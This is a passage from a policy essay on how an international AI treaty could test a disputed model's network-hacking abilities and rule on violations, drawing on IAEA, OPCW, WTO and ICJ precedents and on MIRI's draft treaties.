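The release does show that politics can affect an evaluation without changing a score. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and the release refers to "adversary AI". CAISI counted how often each model repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The release mentions no similar count for misleading claims by the American government. The count may be accurate, but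 choosing to count only the Party's claims was not neutral.

Foreign readers also can't tell whether NIST would have published the evaluation if DeepSeek had won. A commitment to publish every evaluation, on a date set before testing starts, would resolve that doubt with little effort.

A treaty would reverse the government's preference. A Commerce Secretary who wanted American models to stay legal would hope for low scores on dangerous abilities, and the testers would still work for the Commerce Department. B's government would be in the same position.

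Some proposals for international testing have a related problem. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* sensibly suggests that experts from several countries build shared benchmarks for military uses of AI. But it also recommends these benchmarks as a way for the United States to lead in setting standards, and calls it reasonable for the United States to want to counter China's influence in standards bodies. Chinese officials could fairly ask whether such a benchmark was meant to measure models or to help American companies.

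### Who could staff a neutral body

A neutral testing body would have to recruit from a small pool. The best-informed people work for a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, that also hold much of the latest data. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest could affect what companies choose to share.

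They suggested three possible hosts for a yearly report summarising research on advanced AI: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the International Science Council. The network's future was uncertain, the OECD is somewhat exclusive, and the Science Council has weaker funding. If B were China, it might prefer the Science Council, because China was not among the network's founders and does not belong to the OECD. But none of the three is set up to run hacking tests on a secret model.

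The staffing problem is easier if A and B each supply the special skills by submitting their own prompts and tools. The neutral staff would then only have to run the agreed test, catch cheating and record what happened. Many more people can do that than can build a leading model. The staff could come from universities, security companies and the institutes of countries such as Singapore, provided they sold any shares in AI companies and accepted a waiting period before joining one.

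B would still object to specific people among them. Nuclear safeguards agreements let a country refuse a particular inspector, but if it keeps refusing, the Director General can take the matter to the Board, as Findlay notes. An AI treaty could copy this, perhaps with a fixed number of refusals per case.

Governments will also want a say in the results, which could make the process too slow. The UN's climate panel asks 195 governments to approve the summaries of its reports line by line. This gives the findings political weight, but a full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of making optimistic predictions to reach a compromise. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend two separate AI reports, one shaped by governments and a faster one led by independent scientists. For disputes over a single model, governments could approve the test protocol line by line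 before any case begins, but have no power to edit the result.

### Safeguards and their costs

Fixing the methods in advance stops testers from choosing whichever test gives the answer they want. But they may then miss what nobody expected, as the IAEA did when countries used outmoded technology. If B's model finds a way into networks that the protocol doesn't cover, the testers should be free to report it. The report should lead to a new test, but it shouldn't count as a finding that the model has crossed the limit.

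Publishing the data lets outsiders find mistakes. The IAEA, for example, discredited the Niger documents once it had examined them. If the body releases the testers' draft alongside the final report, readers can also see what was edited. But a hacking test has to stay secret while it is in use, so the body would have to wait until the case was over to publish it, and then write a new one. Secrecy also lets states put their own interpretation on what is left out. According to Findlay, Iran and its allies have suggested that when the IAEA did not report on an issue, it was satisfied with Iran's answers.

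A formal way to record dissent gives an unhappy expert an alternative to leaking, and might have helped in the Douma investigation. In 2024, experts from 30 countries advised on the first international report on AI safety, and Ireland's representative objected that its tone was "excessively negative". Including the objection did the report no obvious harm. In a treaty case, the accused state would quote every dissent, and a government might press its own nationals to write one. The body could limit these problems by requiring dissenters to name the exact step or number they dispute, and requiring the majority to reply.

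Teams of mixed nationality make it harder for one country's testers to distort a result unnoticed. They could also give each government an intelligence source inside the other's laboratories, the problem that damaged UNSCOM. They don't protect against errors caused by all the testers using the same software.

*Assessed funding* means that members pay dues set by a formula, so a rich donor cannot pay only for the cases it likes. It offers less protection when one member's dues make up a large part of the budget. The threat Bustani alleged concerned American contributions, and unpaid American dues are the main reason the OPCW is now short of money. A reserve would help. If the largest member owed 22% of a €20 million budget, €4.4 million would cover a year without its payment. Members would have to pay this in advance, and it would go unused in most years.

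Protected tenure would have helped Bustani more than compensation did. The head of a testing body could serve a single term, such as seven years, and be removed early only if an independent panel found serious misconduct. The head should stay in office until the panel decides, because a judgment 15 months after a dismissal comes too late to protect any case under way at the time. A single term also removes the temptation to court members' votes for reappointment, which the OPCW's Director-General needs after four years to serve another four. But members may be stuck with a poor manager for years.

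Limits on inspectors' use of intelligence from governments are the hardest to get right, because inspectors need that intelligence. According to Findlay, by 2015 the IAEA had uncovered only one of the major non-compliance cases, North Korea's, by itself. But governments can supply information that is false or chosen to mislead. Findlay recommends that the agency use only information it reasonably believes, say how credible that information is, and keep in mind that the accused state needs to see the evidence to answer it. Full disclosure could endanger an informant, so some states will share less under such a rule.

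If A supplied intelligence that B's company was hiding a model, the treaty could allow an inspection on that basis, but only the testers' own results would count towards a finding. A would receive the same final report as every other member and nothing else the inspectors had seen.

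## Choosing who makes the ruling, and by what vote

Suppose a neutral team has retested B's model and published a report that neither government can easily dismiss. Someone still has to rule on whether B broke the treaty. A and B could decide this themselves, leave it to a council of states, let the experts' finding stand unless states overturn it, or go to a court. The voting rule matters as much as who decides, because some rules let an accused state block any ruling against it.

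### The parties themselves

Two rivals that would reject any outside judge may still accept an arrangement between themselves. They can show each other intelligence that they would never show to forty governments, and either can correct a breach without publicly losing a dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote such arrangements into their arms treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, created a Standing Consultative Commission where delegates of the two countries met in private. They could discuss complaints but not rule on them. This sometimes worked. In 1975 the Americans complained that the Soviets were using an air-defence radar to track missiles in flight, and the practice soon stopped.

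A harder case began in 1983, when the United States discovered by satellite that the Soviets were building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviets replied that it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted. The commission discussed the radar for years without agreeing. In 1987 the Soviets let members of the US Congress walk through the unfinished building, and in 1989 they agreed to tear it down. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze then told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

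The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 came closer to A and B's problem, because it limited what a missile could do. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have a ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For new cruise missiles, the negotiators even settled something like elicitation, by defining range as the distance a missile could fly in its standard design mode until it ran out of fuel.

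In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia eventually acknowledged the missile but put its maximum range at 480 kilometres. American officials said that Russia had flown it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 from a mobile one to hide what the mobile version could do. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. In January 2019 Russia put the missile's launch canister on display, but American officials did not attend, because a canister doesn't show a missile's range. The United States left the treaty that August. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty, as Scher and colleagues note.

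Both sides could see where the radar stood, so they argued only about its purpose. Judging the missile's range required flight data that the United States would not fully share. That difference helps explain why Moscow conceded the radar case but not the missile case, though politics probably mattered more. Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted a new strategic arms treaty, and Washington had said it would not conclude one while the radar stood. By 2019 neither government had much interest in saving the missile treaty.

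B's model is more like the missile, because A and B disagree about its performance. Their engineers could still sensibly start by comparing logs and tools in a private commission. But B can end that process by continuing to disagree, so the treaty should send the case to another judge after a fixed time, such as two weeks.

### A council of states

A council can rule against a state without that state's agreement, as the IAEA's Board and the OPCW's council have both done. Its ruling also carries more weight than a rival's accusation. Many countries would have a stake in the ruling if anyone could download the model. But governments often protect their allies or avoid taking sides, which matters more if an abstention counts as a no.

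The table applies five voting rules to three real votes: the IAEA Board's finding against Iran in June 2025, its decision in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, and the OPCW council's decision on Syria in July 2020. The Board has 35 members and the OPCW council has 41.

| Rule | Iran, 2025 (19 for, 3 against, 11 abstaining) | Iran, 2026 (23, 3, 8) | Syria, 2020 (29, 3, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
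| More yes than no votes | Passes (needs 12) | Passes (needs 14) | Passes (needs 17) |
| Two-thirds of the yes and no votes | Passes (needs 15) | Passes (needs 18) | Passes (needs 22) |
| More than half of all members | Passes (needs 18) | Passes (needs 18) | Passes (needs 21) |
| Two-thirds of all members | Fails (needs 24) | Fails (needs 24) | Passes (needs 28) |
| Consensus | Fails | Fails | Fails |

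Only three governments opposed each decision, but the Board's 2026 resolution would have fallen one vote short under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members. One member had lost its vote because of unpaid dues. If the rule had counted only the 34 members entitled to vote, the threshold would have been 23 and the resolution would have passed.

The tallies are only a rough guide to how governments would vote under another rule. Some governments may have abstained because they knew the resolution would pass anyway. Others that abstained might have voted no if their votes had been needed to stop it.

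Under a rule of two-thirds of all members, 12 of the Board's 35 governments could block a ruling by abstaining. In a dispute between the United States and China, many governments would be tempted to abstain to avoid offending either. But if the rule ignored abstentions, a handful of votes could be enough to rule against a state.

A treaty could require a ruling to win, for example, both two-thirds of the yes and no votes and at least 15 yes votes on a council of 35. All five of the IAEA Board's contested findings of non-compliance would have met both conditions. The closest was the 2011 finding against Syria, which passed by 17 votes to 6, or 74%.

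Neither the accused state nor its accuser should vote on the case. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both when its council decides whether to stop a challenge inspection. Excluding them rarely changes the result in a council of 35, but it is essential under a consensus rule, because the accused could otherwise veto the ruling.

### Experts whose finding stands unless states overturn it

A technical finding would be harder for allies to block if it took effect automatically and states had to vote to set it aside. The World Trade Organization (WTO) handles trade disputes roughly this way. Under the system it replaced, a losing government could block the report of the panel that heard its case. *Arrested Norm Development* reports that in 1988 the European Economic Community admitted this might seem "illogical", since the blocking government was a party to the dispute.

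WTO members reversed the default, so that they adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless one side appeals or they agree by consensus not to adopt it. This rule is called *reverse consensus*. The winning state would have to join the consensus against a ruling in its favor, so adoption is practically certain when no appeal is pending.

The panel normally has three members, who serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments. Citizens of the disputing countries cannot sit on it unless both sides agree. The panel can ask a group of experts for a written report on a scientific question. Both sides see a draft of the panel's own report and can ask the panel to review particular points. The final version must discuss their arguments.

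A and B could apply the same default to a test report. If the neutral testers found that B's model broke into 70 of 500 networks, that number would stand whatever B's allies thought. But full reverse consensus is too rigid for a measurement, because A alone could stop the council from rejecting an obviously faulty report. A safer rule would let two-thirds of the council set a finding aside on written grounds, such as a broken protocol. This would still protect the testers well. If the IAEA's Board had needed 24 votes to set aside its inspectors' conclusions about Iran in June 2025, the 3 opponents and 11 abstainers would have fallen 10 short.

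The WTO also shows how one member can disable such a system. A losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body, seven people who hear cases in groups of three. Members appoint them by ordinary consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The United States has done so for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few people to hear a case. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the vacancies be filled, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

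A panel's report cannot be adopted while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can block the report by appealing to a body that cannot sit. The reform ended the loser's power to veto a report, but every member can still veto the appointment of appeal judges, which in practice can give the loser its veto back.

The American complaint has some basis. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In a 2020 report, the US trade representative's office also objected that the body had repeatedly missed its 90-day deadline for deciding appeals. Experts whose rulings are final will sometimes exceed their mandate, and a government that cannot correct them through the rules may attack the institution.

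Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, and members have also discussed making panel reports final. An AI treaty could prevent vacancies from blocking its rulings by electing judges by a two-thirds vote, keeping them in office until their successors arrive, and making the first ruling final if nobody is available to hear an appeal within 30 days.

### Courts

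Judges are better placed than testers or diplomats to interpret a treaty. If B argues that A's custom tools amount to "human help", a court can study the text, hear both sides and publish its reasons. Courts have more difficulty when the sides disagree about the science, as two cases at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) show.

Argentina sued Uruguay in 2006 over a pulp mill that it said was polluting the river that forms their border. The two governments' data were as hard to compare as A's and B's test results. One judge observed in an opinion published by the ICJ (2010) that the governments had measured the river's flow at different stations, at different depths and on different dates. They had also sampled the water in different ways.

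The International Court of Justice could have appointed its own experts in the Pulp Mills case but did not. Some of the governments' scientists spoke as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The majority wrote that weighing the evidence was the court's own responsibility. Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma replied in a joint dissent, *Pulp Mills (Joint Diss. Op.)* (2010), that the court's traditional methods were deficient for facts this technical.

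The court ruled in April 2010 that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties, which included informing Argentina in time, but that Argentina had not proved pollution in breach of the treaty. In a separate opinion (ICJ, 2010), Judge Christopher Greenwood agreed with the majority on pollution but thought the procedural breach was narrower. McDermott's note on the case points out that the court refused Argentina any remedy. The mill had been running for more than two years when the court ruled.

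Like the IAEA's Board, the judges found it easier to establish a failure of procedure than a disputed physical fact.

The court was more confident in 2014, in Australia's case against Japan. The international whaling convention let governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan was killing whales in the Antarctic under such permits, and Australia said the research was a cover for commercial whaling. This time the scientists gave evidence as experts and faced cross-examination.

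In the ICJ's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Judgment)* (2014), the judges asked whether the design and execution of Japan's whaling programme were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They avoided deciding what counts as good science. Japan had set a target of about 850 minke whales a year, for example, but caught far fewer without changing its research plan. The court concluded that the permits were not for scientific research, and Japan had to revoke them, according to ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*.

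Critics doubt that the judges stayed out of the science. *The ICJ Whaling Case* argues that they borrowed their test from WTO rulings and adopted a definition of science while denying that they had. It argues that interpreting "scientific research" openly, with help from experts, would have been better. Lima, in a thesis on the court's use of experts, sees steady improvement in its procedures from the pulp mill case onwards.

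A court could likewise ask, on A's complaint, whether the testers' networks, tools and budget were reasonable ways to apply the treaty's threshold, without deciding for itself whether the model can break into networks. That would expose a careless or biased test, but it would not resolve a disagreement between two careful teams that had both made reasonable choices. The treaty needs an agreed protocol for those cases.

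Time and consent are bigger obstacles. Each of the two cases took almost four years, far longer than an AI model stays competitive. Japan had accepted the court's jurisdiction over disputes in general, but in 2015 it excluded those about living marine resources. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so an AI treaty would need its own clause sending disputes to the court.

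The European Union has a faster procedure for a related question, whether a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk". Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of such models. The classification depends mainly on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue at the same time that the model is an exception, which the Commission may accept or reject. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

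A developer whose model the Commission has classified in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts. These rules combine an easily checked number with a chance to argue about what the model can do, and they put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best.

The EU can do this because its member states have already accepted its courts, and a company that wants to sell in Europe has to accept them too. The classification also brings only extra duties, which are milder than the ban in A and B's treaty. A dispute between two governments has neither advantage. But a treaty could borrow the procedure without the EU's courts and replace the Commission with an expert body.

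### Could an accused superpower block a ruling?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California published the most detailed draft of an AI treaty. MIRI's researchers fear that AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction, and their draft would halt progress towards such AI. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A Coalition Technical Body would monitor computer chips and could test models.

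Suppose China accuses the United States of an illegal training run. Under the draft's Article XI, the United States must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 10 days for a reply, and Scher and colleagues think even 5 days may be too slow for AI. If China is not satisfied, it can ask the Executive Council to take up the case. The council can have the technical body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

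The United States could then stop the case. The council needs consensus for all "proactive" decisions, and neither the article on the council nor the one on disputes requires an accused member to stand aside. The draft does not define "proactive", so China might argue that a ruling is not proactive. But two members of the council would still disagree, and the draft has no way to break a tie. Article XI also sets no deadline for the council to rule.

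China could not easily bypass the council either, because a challenge inspection also needs consensus and each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States would even have to approve the individual inspectors.

If the accused had to stand aside in a council of two, the accuser would be the only judge, so the council needs more members before such a rule makes sense. The draft allows the council to expand and to invite other states to join its debates, but it does not promise those states a vote. For now, the council can rule against any country except its own two members, which build most of the strongest models.

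Scher and colleagues chose this structure because they think that no agreement is viable without both countries and that fewer decision-makers can act faster. The draft also gives each country some protection before a dispute starts, because a training run of more than 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. China could not obtain a ruling against a declared American run, but it could refuse to let the run begin. It would not have this protection against a run that the United States had hidden.

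For hidden runs, the draft lets states act on their own. Article XII allows a state to take "Protective Actions" without a ruling if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These can include cyberattacks and air strikes, normally after milder steps such as sanctions. The council reviews the action afterwards, but again by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was disproportionate. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, though waiting achieves little if the accused can block it. They concede that no agreement can guarantee that states will wait.

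### Why the draft limits computing power

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they want to stop a dangerous model from existing at all. So their draft limits computing power instead, banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They also point out that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words. A council would find it easier to rule on a count of operations than on whether something is "well-defended".

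Disputes about capability would probably return later, though. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year. If that continued for three years, a run at the limit would achieve what had three years earlier taken 27 times as much computing power (3³), or 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The draft bans much AI research to slow this trend. It also has the technical body test permitted models to see whether the limits need to change.

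The head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If American and Chinese experts disagreed about whether a legally trained model had become dangerous, they would repeat A and B's argument as a dispute about where to set the limit, and either country could veto the change.

### An earlier draft with majority voting

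*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from September 2025, would allow rulings against the United States or China because no council member has a veto. The council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the other parties help to elect for two-year terms. The draft accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, and its authors admit that they are not well versed in international law.

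Appointing or dismissing the head of the technical staff takes a two-thirds vote, or 10 votes if all 15 council members count. So does exempting certain kinds of AI from the training limits. A challenge inspection needs a majority of the council, or 8 votes. A ruling that a state has violated the treaty falls under "all other decisions", which also need only a majority.

If the United States were accused, it could therefore vote for itself and still lose. But the draft is unclear about what kind of majority a ruling requires. A majority of all members would be 8 votes, while a majority of those present could be as few as 6, if only the minimum of 10 attend. A superpower is unlikely to accept that 6 governments could order it to give up AI hardware, one of the penalties the council can impose.

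It is also odd to require more votes to dismiss an official than to find a state in violation. The higher threshold for dismissal does protect technical staff from the kind of pressure José Bustani faced at the OPCW. But a ruling that could lead to sanctions or a recommendation of air strikes seems to need at least as much support.

The United States and China might join the November draft's council because neither could lose a ruling there, but that also means the council could not settle a dispute between them. The September draft's council could settle one, but they might never join it. A compromise would still require consensus to change the treaty and its limits, where the two countries have most to lose from being outvoted. A larger council, without the accused and the accuser, could then rule on individual cases under limits that both had already accepted.

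### What a Security Council veto would block

A ruling against B would have little force if every penalty needed the Security Council's approval, because any of the five permanent members could veto penalties against itself or a friendly state. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the UN's sanctions on Iran. The IAEA's Board had reported Iran eight days earlier. The resolution received 11 votes in favour, with 2 abstentions, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

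The General Assembly discussed the veto on 1 October, as reported in Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), but it cannot override a veto. The Security Council still met later that month to discuss the Board's report, over Russian and Chinese objections, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so it cannot prevent a discussion.

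The sanctions had returned by default in 2025, so no single country could veto them, but the monitors needed a new vote in favor, and that vote failed. If an AI treaty makes a penalty automatic, the inspectors who check it and their budget should also continue automatically.

How much a Security Council veto matters depends on who made the ruling. If A and B keep the dispute between themselves, A can appeal to the Security Council, but B or its patron can veto any measure. If a council of states made the ruling, a veto doesn't overturn it, and the council can still apply penalties in the treaty, such as suspending B's vote. An ICJ judgment is binding, but a state that wants it enforced has to ask the Security Council. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment Nicaragua had won. MIRI's November draft mentions an appeal to the Security Council as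 a step before force, but both members of the draft's own council hold Security Council vetoes.

The WTO's design depends least on the Security Council. If the losing state does not comply, the winner can ask permission to raise trade barriers in return, and reverse consensus applies to that request too. A could similarly get permission to stop selling computer chips to B. Retaliation works better for a large economy than a small one. A treaty could help small states by letting every member join in the restriction.

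The treaty should require separate votes on the ruling and the heavier penalties. A ruling of "crossed" could automatically require B's company to withdraw the model and hold back any unpublished weights. Sanctions would need a second vote. Governments that accept the evidence but fear escalation could then vote for the ruling and against sanctions.

### Appeals and new tests

WTO appeals are limited to questions of law. The same limit would suit an AI treaty, because an appeal panel of lawyers could review what "human help" means but should not count the break-ins again. A claim that the testers broke the protocol would go back to a technical team.

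The WTO's timetable would be too slow. A panel aims to report within three months in urgent cases, and an appeal should normally take 60 days. Together they would take about five of the six months that B's model might stay competitive. Appeals should take days or weeks and should not suspend an order to hold back weights. Otherwise B could lose the case, appeal, and publish the weights while it waited.

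Some rulings will also become outdated. Scher and colleagues note that someone could discover a way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better on a critical test. A ruling of "not crossed" should therefore record the model version, tools and budget used, and lapse if a new method greatly improves the model's performance. The ICJ is stricter about reopening its judgments. A state must present a decisive fact that was unknown at the time, within six months of discovering it and ten years of the judgment.

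If reopening were too easy, A could keep testing until it got a lucky result. A waiting period would limit this. With a 5% error rate, monthly tests would give a model exactly at the threshold an 84% chance of at least one "crossed" result within three years. Testing every six months, as in the EU's waiting period for developers, would lower that chance to 26%.

A should therefore have to show what has changed before it gets another test, and the council should judge the new result together with the earlier ones. B deserves the same chance after losing. B might show that the test networks contained a mistake, or that its company has removed the ability from a new version. The new version would need its own test, and the ruling against the old version would stand.

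Even a late ruling against an open-weight model can affect B's next release. Every other member also learns from the ruling which tools and tests revealed the ability, so members should have less to argue about in the next dispute.
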